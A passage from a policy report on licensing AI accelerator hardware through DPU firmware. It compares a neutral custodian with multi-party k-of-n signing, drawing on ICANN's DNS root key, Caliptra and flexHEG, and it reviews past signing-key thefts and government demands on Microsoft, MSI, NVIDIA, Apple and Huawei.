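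The government had largely abandoned Clipper by 1996. Blaze's discovery hurt its credibility, and few customers wanted it. Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed it, and foreign customers had little reason to buy equipment whose traffic the US government could decrypt. Using Clipper was voluntary, and people could get strong encryption software that gave no government a key.

A DPU licence differs from Clipper because it can limit a job without exposing the job's contents. Buyers also have fewer alternatives to advanced AI hardware than they had to Clipper phones. Compulsory licences could therefore have a better chance of success at home than Clipper had, but the Clipper precedent is more worrying for a regulator that wants to license DPUs abroad.

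### Whether foreign buyers would accept the cards

Satellites are another example. In 1998, Congress placed commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, which they advertised as "ITAR-free" after the name of the rules. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman who voted for the restrictions, recounts this history and warns that the proposed chip laws could have the same effect. It reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

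He was arguing against the bills, and Huawei's growth is weak evidence that buyers fear American controls, because US export restrictions and China's own industrial policy would both have increased demand for Huawei's products. But Beijing's summons to NVIDIA over suspected hidden access in the H20 suggests that even the possibility of foreign control matters to China. A DPU that openly needed a licence from Washington would be much harder to sell there.

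The United States could offer something in return. Petrie suggests that licensing might allow manufacturers to sell chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) also argued that security mechanisms could lead to larger and faster shipments to international partners. An ally with no other source of advanced accelerators might accept that bargain. China would have much more reason to refuse if one foreign government could stop its clusters, but it might consider cards that needed approval from several states, including China.

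## The case for a neutral party or several key holders

Two arrangements could keep any one government or company from controlling the cards. One is a neutral custodian, an organisation with no stake in the AI industry that holds the signing key for everyone and signs updates according to published rules. The other is shared control, in which parties that distrust one another each hold their own key and the cards accept an update only if enough of them sign it.

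A neutral custodian can look like a group of separate key holders, because it may also require several people to be present before it signs. The difference is whether one organisation can produce a valid signature without outside help. If it can, a card cannot distinguish a signature made under the rules from one that the organisation's management ordered in secret.

The best argument for a custodian is that somebody has to do the work. An organisation with permanent staff can guard its equipment, keep to a timetable and respond to problems at any hour, and the public knows whom to blame if it fails. It also doesn't sell accelerators or cloud computing. Adding a custodian to a card is simple because the card needs only one more public key.

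Shared control suits rivals better than a neutral party does, because it doesn't require an institution that every major power would trust to enforce rules on AI. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider such an institution extremely difficult to find or create. China, for example, would not have to believe that a custodian in Geneva was free of American influence, because an update could require China's own signature. Shared control also protects against theft, since a thief could do nothing with one key alone.

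### ICANN and the DNS root key

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, already acts as custodian of a signing key for the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The DNS originally had little protection against forged answers, so engineers added a system of signatures called DNSSEC. Each level of the DNS authenticates the keys of the level below, and a single root key sits at the top. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, keep a copy of the public half of the root key and check everything else against it. ICANN has managed the private half since 2010.

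ICANN stores the key in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign data without releasing the key. It keeps them at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, shows a photograph of a signing ceremony in El Segundo. ICANN holds about four of these a year, and each has roughly the same steps:

1. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone (the top-level file of the DNS), sends ICANN the keys it will use to sign that file over the next few months.
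2. ICANN's staff and outside key holders meet in front of cameras. Each site has seven of these holders, who come from the internet's technical community in several countries, and at least three must take part to activate the module.
3. A Verisign representative reads out a hash of the request, and the others compare it with the hash on the screen.
4. The module signs the keys, and ICANN publishes the video, the logs and the script that its staff followed.

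ICANN has distributed the backup among a separate group of seven keyholders, according to PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN*. Recovering the key takes five of them.

Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, calls the process highly transparent. He works for ICANN, but outsiders can check much of this. In July 2024, ICANN (2024) announced that the accounting firm RSM had completed the fourteenth consecutive yearly audit of the key's management and found no exceptions. ICANN also consults the public on technical changes. In early 2026, it took comments for two months on a plan to change the root key's algorithm. Its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarises the 12 submissions, which included technical objections.

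However, the outside holders are less independent than their number suggests. ICANN selects them, owns the equipment and employs the people who run the ceremony. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to ICANN, the holders temporarily attended only remotely, so people in the room had to handle their credentials for them. Both sites are also in the United States, so a government that distrusted the US government would find little reassurance in some of the holders living elsewhere.

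### The key change of October 2026

On 11 October 2026, ICANN switched to a new root key for only the second time. A resolver that still trusted only the old key could have stopped finding websites for its users. ICANN had postponed the first switch from October 2017 to October 2018 after seeing confusing signals from the root servers (ICANN, *The Recent KSK Rollover*, 2018).

This time ICANN published the new key 21 months early, in January 2025. Resolvers with automatic updates accept a new root key only if the old key has signed it and they have seen it for at least 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that an attacker with a bogus key would therefore have to keep control for over a month before resolvers trusted it. According to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had accepted the new key by July 2026.

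JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement of 15 October that it had completed the switch to the new key on schedule. ICANN was still assessing reports of problems on some systems. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

The change was also about five years late. Slides from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, give the intended interval as three years, but this change came after eight. ICANN attributes the delay to the pandemic and then to new security modules, which required it to generate another key. The delay did little harm because the old key still worked, but a custodian that took five years to replace faulty firmware would have failed at its job.

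### Why firmware is harder to sign

ICANN signs a short list, which the DNS-OARC slides describe as a set of zone-signing and key-signing keys. The people at the ceremony can confirm that the list came from Verisign, has the right format and has correct dates. They don't have to decide whether the list is a good one, and two honest people with the same list will reach the same answer in minutes.

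Suppose a custodian receives version 8 of the DPU firmware, which contains the 1,000-accelerator limit. Comparing hashes would show that everyone in the room has the same file, but it would not reveal an exemption for one company's account, which might be a single condition in hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The reviewers would have to find that condition and check that the update did not open a new security hole. They might have only days, whereas ICANN knows months ahead what it will sign. Someone could also make far more money from a hidden exemption than from a badly formatted DNS key.

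A policy file is much more like a DNS key set than firmware is. If the file lowers the limit from 1,000 accelerators to 800, a custodian can check the number, the start date and the legal decision behind it. ICANN's procedure would work for such files with few changes. It would not work for firmware unless the custodian also had a large engineering team, and the custodian's judgement would then matter more than its signing ceremonies.

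A DPU custodian would also have more power over its users than ICANN has. If ICANN abused the root key, a resolver operator could turn off DNSSEC checking and still look up names. The owner of a governed card could not opt out this way, because a card that let its owner ignore the custodian could not enforce the limit.

### Caliptra's two signatures

Caliptra, an open-source project started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, offers a simple form of shared control. It is a root of trust for data-centre chips, a small block of circuitry that a designer builds into a larger chip. Caliptra can require its firmware to carry the signature of the owner, typically a cloud operator, as well as the vendor's. Neither party can then introduce firmware that the other has not approved.

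*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) names Caliptra among the open-source projects that could contribute to an internationally trusted design. Caliptra's two signers would not be enough for the limit on job size, because NVIDIA and a cloud operator both earn more from larger jobs and might both sign an exemption. A chip designer could instead give the second signature to a regulator or a custodian. But either signer could then block an update forever by not signing it, which is why most proposals for shared control have more than two key holders and do not require all of them to sign.

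### Three signatures out of five

The flexHEG design uses k-of-n approval. The card stores the public keys of n authorised holders. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for checking a firmware update. The card computes the firmware's hash, ignores repeat signatures and signatures from anyone who isn't an authorised holder, and checks the rest. It accepts the update as soon as it has counted k valid signatures.

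With a 3-of-5 rule, any three holders can release version 8, and any three can block it by refusing to sign, because the remaining two are not enough. In general, if k of n holders must sign, blocking an update takes n − k + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few, since two refusals out of five would leave three willing signers.

Some invented figures show what is at stake in the choice of k. Assume that each holder has a 5% chance per year of losing control of its key and a 10% chance of being unavailable when an update needs its signature. Assume also that the holders' failures are independent and that a stolen key stays usable until the end of the year. To forge an update under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker needs three, four or five stolen keys:

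10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.12%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. Three absent holders are enough to block an update, so replacing 0.05 with 0.1 and 0.95 with 0.9 gives the chance that an update is blocked, about 0.86%. The chances for the other rules are calculated in the same way.

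| Signatures needed | Chance of a forged update in a year | Chance that absences block a given update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

On these assumptions, 3-of-5 is much better than a single holder at both preventing forgery and avoiding delays. Requiring all five holders to sign makes forgery almost impossible but would delay two updates in every five. With one update a month, absences would delay at least one update in 72% of years under a single holder, about 10% of years under 3-of-5, and practically every year under 5-of-5.

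### One government, three holders

The low figure for forgery depends heavily on the key holders being independent. Suppose the five holders are NVIDIA, an association of American cloud operators, a US regulator, a Chinese agency and a Swiss laboratory. US law covers the first three, so the group is less diverse than it looks. If there is a 2% chance in a given year that the US government orders those three to sign a secret update and they obey, the chance of a forged update rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%, eighteen times as high. The US government could also block any update by telling the same three to refuse.

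The card can reject a second signature from NVIDIA, but it cannot detect whether three different holders acted on one instruction.

A 4-of-5 rule would stop Washington from signing alone, but Washington could still block updates, and so could any other two holders acting together. It would be better to change the membership so that no government can compel more than two of the five. If Washington controlled two, it would need a third key from outside its reach. If we again assume an invented 5% chance that any given holder has lost its key, there is a 14% chance that at least one of the other three has, so even two compelled holders are a serious weakness.

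Holders can also fail together without any government involvement. If all five kept their keys in the same model of security module, one flaw in that model could expose every key. If all five relied on one laboratory to review the code, a mistake there would lead them all to sign flawed code.

### flexHEG's network card

Counting signatures helps only if the operator cannot interfere with the count. In flexHEG, updates are checked and rules applied by a small "guarantee processor", which can be separate from the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne favour putting it on the network card because a data centre can replace the card without redesigning the accelerator, as Amazon already does in its NVL72 systems.

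They would make the card an "interlock", a component that data must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The guarantee processor would control the card's encryption keys and read samples of the traffic from a buffer. It could also read the accelerator's memory directly, repeat a small fraction of the calculations and check whether the results matched what the developer had declared. The accelerator could remain a black box, so its maker would not need to reveal trade secrets.

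The encryption would probably take little computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic an H100 accelerator sends toward the wider network would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for its NVLink traffic. But an interlock on the network card would not cover the NVLink traffic inside a rack.

Rival states would also have to trust the guarantee processor, whoever held the signing keys. Their experts could compare its open-source design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. Aarne and Petrie describe a version for two hostile blocs in which each bloc supplies a processor and the device locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then use a back door in its own processor to break the rules, but either could sabotage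 the other's data centres by making its processor disagree.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose detailed tests on about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. It would probably miss a batch of fifty, which would be far too few to run an illegal job on thousands of accelerators but might be enough to steal a model.

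The design is far from ready to install. The largest cloud companies have their own hardware and protocols for managing networks, and Petrie and Aarne expect replacing these to be costly. They estimate that an open guarantee processor alone would take 10 to 40 person-years of work, and that a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million.

### Different thresholds for different decisions

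Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changes to a parameter within a fixed range. On the example cluster, new firmware could need four of five signatures, while three could set the limit anywhere between 500 and 1,500 accelerators. Three rogue holders could then make the rule 50% looser but could not remove it. The lower threshold also suits changes to the limit because a holder can check a number without reading any code.

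The threshold for changing the list of holders should be at least as high as the one for approving firmware. Otherwise, three holders who failed to get their firmware approved could replace the other two and try again.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a threshold of one for operating licences, meaning that a licence from any of several major states would be enough. No state could then shut down a foreign data centre unless all the others also refused to license it. This protects operators from political pressure, but it also lets any one of those states keep smuggled cards running.

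### When everyone must agree

Major states may not accept majority voting. Aarne and Petrie warn that a group with enough votes could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, or threaten to do so until that country shared its technology. They therefore expect each major state to demand a veto. In their basic design, a small group of "approvers", such as major states or blocs, must all sign every update. Smaller countries could share one approver's seat.

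Unanimity protects each approver from the others, but the approver most willing to accept risk effectively sets the rule. If the United States and a European bloc wanted to cut the limit from 1,000 accelerators to 500 and China did not, the limit would stay at 1,000, as it would if China wanted the cut and the United States refused. Each extra approver makes new rules slower and harder to pass.

To ensure that approved updates also reach the cards, each flexHEG update expires after a limited time, for example three months. A card with expired firmware locks until its operator installs a newer version. Petrie and colleagues would let the approvers shorten or lengthen this interval as circumstances change. If an agreement only verified compliance, operators could install updates voluntarily and the cards would report which version they had installed.

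Combining vetoes with expiry dates is dangerous, because one approver could shut down every card in the world by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly bad case, in which a state secretly learns to bypass the lock on its own chips and then refuses to approve any more updates, which stops its rivals' data centres but not its own.

Their remedy is to let fewer approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. A dispute about version 9 would then leave version 8 and its limit in force.

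### Secret double signing

Extensions create a new way to cheat. Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states, and that any one of them can extend version 8. All three sign version 9, which lowers the limit to 500 accelerators per job. One of them then secretly signs an extension of version 8 and sends it only to its own data centres. Cards there continue to allow jobs of 1,000 accelerators, and the extension would contain no sign that version 9 exists.

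Aarne and Petrie offer three partial remedies:

- Require a majority to sign extensions. The cheat would then need an accomplice, but any two of the three approvers could refuse to extend and hold the third to ransom.
- Make the cards prove which version they are running and block any return to an older one. A state could still claim that some cards were lost in transit and run them in a hidden data centre.
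- Keep each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. This needs more research, and the other approvers would have to trust that device too.

A log that anyone could read would also help. If cards accepted an extension only with proof that it appeared in the log, the other approvers would at least know about the extension and could demand an explanation before the cheating state had gained much.

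### A guaranteed minimum

Under a baseline ruleset, a card with expired firmware would fall back to a limited set of permissions instead of locking completely, and no later update could take those permissions away. The ruleset might always allow jobs of up to 100 accelerators. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because it would prevent the approvers from banning small computations.

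The fallback would also make majority voting easier to accept, since a state that disliked a new rule could refuse it and keep the minimum. But a major power would probably not accept being limited to 100 accelerators while its rivals trained frontier models, so it would still want a veto.

The fallback's main weakness is also that it is permanent. Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could fix a security flaw in it without the operators' cooperation. If a counting error let ten groups of 100 accelerators work as one, operators could deliberately let their firmware expire and exploit the error for as long as the cards lasted. The approvers also have to decide how much the fallback allows, because a high limit leaves little to govern and a very low one is almost the same as a complete lock.

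### Rules that can only loosen

Another way to protect operators is a ratchet, which allows rules to be loosened but never tightened. For the limit on job size, the card could enforce this by rejecting any new limit below the current one. Aarne and Petrie note that voluntary updates have roughly the same effect, because operators will install only updates that give them more freedom.

A ratchet protects operators against a hostile group of key holders, but it does not protect the public against holders who are too lenient. If an attacker stole enough keys to raise the limit from 1,000 to 20,000, the honest holders could not lower it again. If updates are voluntary, operators will also leave unpatched any flaws that benefit them.

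Aarne and Petrie suggest that a ratchet might suit the period after a major AI accident. Governments could start with very strict rules on new chips, then allow more kinds of work as they learned what was safe. However, better algorithms could later make even the permitted work dangerous, and the ratchet would prevent governments from tightening the rules again.

### Choosing the holders

In Aarne and Petrie's design, the approvers' public keys go into the guarantee processor during assembly. Governments therefore have to agree on the key holders before production starts, and someone has to watch the factory load the right keys. If governments left the choice until later, the vendor would in practice choose the first holders.

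ICANN can choose its own key holders because resolvers around the world already accept its authority. A new body for DPUs could not count on such acceptance. States would probably want to appoint their own holders and remove any who displeased them, which would make the holders representatives of governments instead of neutral experts. Fixed terms would give holders some independence, though not much if their government could pressure their families and employers.

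The DNS offers a useful precaution for replacing key holders. The cards could publish any change to the list of key holders in their attestation reports and wait 30 days before accepting a new holder's key, which would give the existing holders time to notice a forged change. That delay would be too long for a security patch but reasonable for a change of membership.

### Reviewers, patches and money

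Five signatures give more protection than one only if the holders check the code separately. Each holder could compile the published source itself to confirm that the file it is signing has not been switched, but finding a hidden exemption in the source takes specialists, and a small state might have none to spare. Aarne and Petrie argue that each choice in an international design should be justified in detail, so that rivals can question anything that seems to have an ulterior motive. The same rule could apply to updates, which would catch more than a simple signature check but would be slow.

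NVIDIA would still have to write most of the urgent patches. The holders could let any two of the five approve an emergency update for fourteen days, after which it would need the usual three signatures. With the invented figures above, this would cut the chance that an update is blocked from 0.86% to 0.05% but raise the yearly chance of a forged update from 0.12% to 2.3%. The cards should also reject a second emergency update until three holders have approved the first. Otherwise, two rogue holders could stay in control by approving a new one every fourteen days.

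If each of five holders employed ten engineers as reviewers at $300,000 a year each, the total would be $15 million a year, or $15 per card on annual sales of a million cards. These figures are invented too, but they suggest that cost would not be the main obstacle. The source of the money matters more. A levy on cards would give the holders a reason to want more cards sold, while a government that paid the salaries could threaten to stop paying. Funding the salaries several years in advance would reduce both problems.

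### Liability for a bad update

If an approved update stopped the example cluster for a day, the outage would cost $720,000 in lost rent, assuming each of the 10,000 accelerators rents for $3 an hour. A fault affecting every governed cluster could cost far more than a non-profit custodian's total assets. Under shared control, each of the five key holders could blame the others or the vendor that wrote the code.

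Each key holder could be liable only for breaking the agreed procedure, for example by signing without compiling the source or by missing the deadline for an emergency patch. Nobody would accept the role if it carried unlimited liability, but a holder with no liability would have little reason to read the code before signing. The vendor is the obvious party to pay for defects, because it writes the firmware and earns money from the cards.

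Even that would be hard to enforce against a state. An operator in Malaysia could sue NVIDIA, but a suit against a Chinese or American government agency would probably fail, since states are usually immune from such claims in foreign courts. The agreement would need its own compensation fund, which the levy on cards could finance, and a tribunal whose decisions the member states had promised to accept.

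## How key holders have lost, misused or been forced to use their keys

Thieves can steal a signing key, a government can order its holder to use it, and the holder can refuse to sign an update that other people need. The choice among a vendor, an operator, a regulator and a shared body depends partly on which of them is least likely to fail in these ways. Nobody appears to have used DPUs to enforce a compute limit yet, so the evidence comes from ordinary computers, phones and email.

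The damage from a theft depends heavily on where the matching public key is stored. If it is on the holder's own servers, the holder can stop accepting the stolen key almost at once. If it is in a device's rewritable memory, someone has to update each device. If a hash of the public key is in the device's fuses, the device may accept the stolen key for the rest of its life.

### Microsoft's email key

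In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began reading the email of senior US officials. The hackers had a private key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign access tokens, which show a mail server that a user has logged in. With the key, they could make their own tokens. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, they got into accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

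The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open corporate and government ones too. It was also still in service after March 2021, when Microsoft had planned to retire it. Microsoft replaced these consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no alarm to tell staff how old an active key was. ICANN was also years late in changing the DNS root key, but as far as anyone knows, nobody had stolen that key.

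The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023, the department's security team noticed unusual access to its mail. An alert the team had written then pointed to the same problem, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. The department told Microsoft on 16 June, and Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. Once someone had noticed the theft, recovery was quick because Microsoft ran the servers that checked the tokens.

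Microsoft never worked out how the hackers got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key and that the hackers broke the encryption with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of this, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys as well. A DPU vendor in the same position could replace the stolen key and still be unable to assure a regulator that the new one was safe.

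### MSI and the keys in the fuses

The ransomware group Money Message stole about 1.5 terabytes of data from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards, in March 2023. When MSI did not pay, the group began publishing the data. The security company Binarly found that it included private keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products, and keys for Intel Boot Guard, Intel's form of secure boot, that affected 166 products (*Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys*, 2023). Earlier press accounts, such as Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, put the number of products affected by the Boot Guard keys at 116.

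Boot Guard checks two keys. The chip's fuses contain a hash of the first key, which signs a short file identifying the second key. The second key signs a description of the firmware that may start. The data stolen from MSI included both private keys. If the thieves had taken only the second, MSI could have used the first to authorize a replacement, and rollback protection could have blocked the old file. But MSI can't replace the first key on these chips, because nobody can rewrite the fuses. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) gives this as the reason that devices are still vulnerable to leaks from years ago.

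The stolen files also included an Intel debugging key that Binarly considered more powerful than the Boot Guard keys. Binarly found the same key on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller manufacturers. The key may have been left over from pre-production versions, in which case finished hardware should reject it.

Binarly found no malicious code in the firmware on MSI's website, and MSI advised customers to download updates only from there. That is sensible advice for owners who want genuine firmware, but an operator under a compute limit may want to replace it. If NVIDIA's root key leaked, the operator of the example cluster could sign a version without the 1,000-accelerator limit and install it on all 2,500 DPUs.

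An expiring licence would not solve this problem, because the operator could also remove the code that checks it. Reliable attestation could still expose the forged firmware. A regulator would then have to send inspectors or make the operator replace the cards. Before relying on BlueField cards, a regulator should ask NVIDIA whether it can use any spare fuses to replace a stolen root key and permanently reject the old one.

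### A test key that went on sale

American Megatrends International (AMI) supplies the basic firmware code that many computer manufacturers adapt for their products. The code came with a test version of the platform key, which controls a computer's UEFI secure boot settings. AMI labelled the test key's certificate "DO NOT TRUST" and apparently expected manufacturers to replace the key with their own, but many sold computers with the test key still in place.

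Someone, apparently an employee of a company that builds devices for other brands, then put the private half of one such key in a public GitHub repository, protected only by a four-character password. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) found 22 different untrusted platform keys, including AMI's, across almost 850 device models, but found the private half of only one. One AMI test key appeared on 364 products, from gaming laptops to server motherboards, so anyone who stole it from one company could attack the customers of several others.

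The industry had known about test keys in finished products since 2016. The number of affected firmware releases fell for a few years and then rose again. In 2019, a Linux firmware distribution service began searching firmware for the words "DO NOT TRUST" and "DO NOT SHIP", but the search missed keys in compressed files. TechSpot reported that researchers later found test keys in voting machines, medical devices and cash machines.

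Unlike MSI's fused keys, a platform key is stored in rewritable memory, so it can be replaced, but the owner has to do it. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, advised owners to install new firmware and pointed them to a tool from Microsoft and its partners for replacing the test key. People uploaded 12,662 firmware images to Binarly's free checking service, and about one in ten contained an untrusted key. By the time of their 2025 talk, Matrosov and Pagani had seen no vulnerable firmware released that year.

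### NVIDIA's stolen certificates

NVIDIA has also lost signing keys. In 2022, the hacking group LAPSUS$ published files stolen from the company, including two certificates for signing Windows software and their private keys. Within days, researchers found malware signed with the stolen keys, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. Threatpost reported that the signed programs included Mimikatz, which collects passwords and other credentials, and several tools for controlling a computer remotely. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of victims.

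The two leaked Nvidia certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows could still load drivers signed with them because it made an exception for certificates issued before 29 July 2015. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* adds that when Windows verified a driver, it did not check whether the certificate had expired or been revoked. Later versions of Windows 10 required a stricter type of certificate when Secure Boot was on, which gave some protection.

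The stolen certificates were for Windows software, and there is no public evidence that NVIDIA has lost the keys for BlueField's firmware. But the theft shows that an expiry date is useless if the device does not enforce it. A DPU would need rollback protection or a clock that the operator could not turn back.

### More mistakes in 2024 and 2025

A researcher told Binarly in March 2025 about another possible leak of Boot Guard keys. Clevo, a company that builds laptops for other brands, had left private keys in a firmware update package, along with manuals and internal tools. Matrosov and Pagani list 11 affected firmware versions, most of them for Gigabyte laptops and the newest from February 2025. The keys again could not be replaced on those machines, because their hashes are fused into the hardware.

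Google researchers found that AMD's check on microcode, the lowest-level instructions that control a processor, relied on an example key published in a US government standard. AMD had used the key from the first generation of its Zen processors to at least the fourth. Because the key was public, attackers could forge microcode updates without stealing anything.

Supermicro, a server manufacturer, used a test key to sign parts of the firmware for its management controllers. The key had not leaked. Matrosov and Pagani say that nothing changed after they reported the use of the test key.

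Microsoft kept its private key secret but mistakenly signed a UEFI program that could be used to bypass secure boot, and almost every computer trusted that signature. A custodian can do similar damage without losing its key if it approves firmware it has not examined properly.

Revocation can also fail after a problem is known. UEFI computers keep a list of programs they must refuse to run, and the UEFI Forum, an industry body, publishes the reference copy. In July 2024, Microsoft added several dangerous programs to its own version of the list, but the Forum's version did not include them, so many non-Microsoft systems continued to accept them for about six months. Under shared control of DPUs, the key holders would need one official list of revoked firmware and a way to confirm that every card had received it.

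### The FBI asks for Apple's signature

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI obtained an iPhone 5C one of them had used but did not have the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the phone. She did so without first hearing from Apple, according to Weintraub's *Apple Argues It Should Not Be Compelled to Write Software* (2016).

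Apple would have to write a special version of the iPhone's software that turned off the automatic erasure, removed the delays between passcode guesses and let the FBI submit guesses electronically. The software would run only on this phone, and Apple could keep it on its own premises. The FBI could not do this alone because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed.

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. The US Attorney for the Central District of California argued in the *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) that Apple was closely connected to the case because it made the phone and controlled which software could run on it, that the work would not be a great burden, and that the search could not succeed without Apple.

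Apple (2016) replied that Congress had never given courts the power to make a company create such software, and estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also argued that code is speech, so the order would violate the First Amendment by compelling Apple to speak (quoted in Digital Trends' *Apple files a motion to vacate the FBI's request*). Its most practical objection was that other prosecutors would soon ask for the same thing: "Once the floodgates open, they cannot be closed" (quoted in ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order requiring it to develop software*).

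In March 2016, the US Attorney for the Central District of California said in the *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* that Apple might instead hand over its source code and signing key. The government had not asked for them because it thought Apple would like that even less than its existing request. A DPU vendor could face the same choice between signing what a government wants and giving the government the means to sign it.

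No appeal court ruled on the dispute. The government asked to postpone a hearing planned for 22 March, and on 28 March it told the court that it had got into the phone and no longer needed Apple's help. The US attorney, Eileen Decker, said a third party had helped, according to DW's *US unlocks San Bernardino killer's iPhone* (2016). The court then cancelled its order. At about the same time, a federal judge in New York refused a similar request, as JURIST's *DOJ drops case against Apple after unlocking iPhone* (2016) notes. The government dropped its challenge to that refusal in April, after someone gave it the passcode. The two cases therefore left open whether a US court could make NVIDIA sign special DPU firmware.

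The FBI's request also shows that a government can demand signed software that runs only on chosen devices. NVIDIA could be compelled to sign firmware that exempts one cluster from the 1,000-accelerator limit and won't run anywhere else. An inspector who checked other companies' cards would find nothing unusual.

### Britain's secret notice to Apple

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government give a company a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. In early 2025, newspapers reported that Apple had received one concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices. The Record explains that Apple has no copy of the keys, so it cannot read the data even when a court orders it to. Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain that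 February.

A court filing later showed that the notice would cover iCloud users anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. But in October, the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new order in September.

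Apple's first legal challenge ended that month without a ruling on whether the notice was lawful. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed it because circumstances had changed, according to Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges hearing the current case. Apple brought a second challenge in July 2026. On 19 November, the Tribunal ruled that the parties could publicly confirm that Apple had received a notice. The government had argued that confirmation would harm national security. The Tribunal replied that anyone with a passing interest already knew about the notice, according to Crane (2026) in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*.

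The wording of the notice is still secret, and the parties hope for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple argues that Britain cannot order interception abroad or dictate which security features a company offers, and that the government did not consult it properly. Apple also argues that the notice interferes disproportionately with human rights and discriminates against the company. Apple says it has never carried out the order.

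Britain could make this demand without holding any keys, unlike the US government with its Clipper chip. Apple did not hold the users' keys either, but it wrote the software that protected them and could change it. A DPU vendor would be in a similar position if a neutral custodian held the signing key. A government could order the vendor to write a hidden exemption, then try to get it signed.

Apple could avoid building the access by withdrawing a feature from new and existing users. NVIDIA could stop selling cards in a country, but the cards already there would still accept NVIDIA's signature. Secrecy makes the risk harder to measure, because an inspector could easily conclude that no order existed when there was a secret one. In Apple's case, official confirmation came almost two years after the first reports. Carmichael and colleagues also describe a letter in which two members of the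 US Congress said that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president but not them.

### Huawei loses Google's support

In May 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. Huawei's phones ran Google's Android. A temporary licence, which Commerce extended several times until August 2020, let Google keep supporting phones already on the market. But Google could not supply its apps and services for new models, so from September 2019 Huawei launched phones without the Google Play store or the updates Google delivered through its own services.

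Google withheld its support because of US law, not because of a dispute with Huawei. A vendor that wants to help a foreign operator could face a similar restriction, and so could a shared body if enough of its key holders were in one country.

Google did not hold the key to Huawei's firmware, though, so Huawei could still write and sign its own updates to Android's open-source code. It later developed a replacement system. An operator of BlueField cards could write and sign updates only for the software above the pre-boot code. If US law stopped NVIDIA from helping, the operator could keep running the old pre-boot code but could not fix a flaw in it.

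### How the failures compare

| Case | Who controlled the key or updates | What went wrong | Known reach | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
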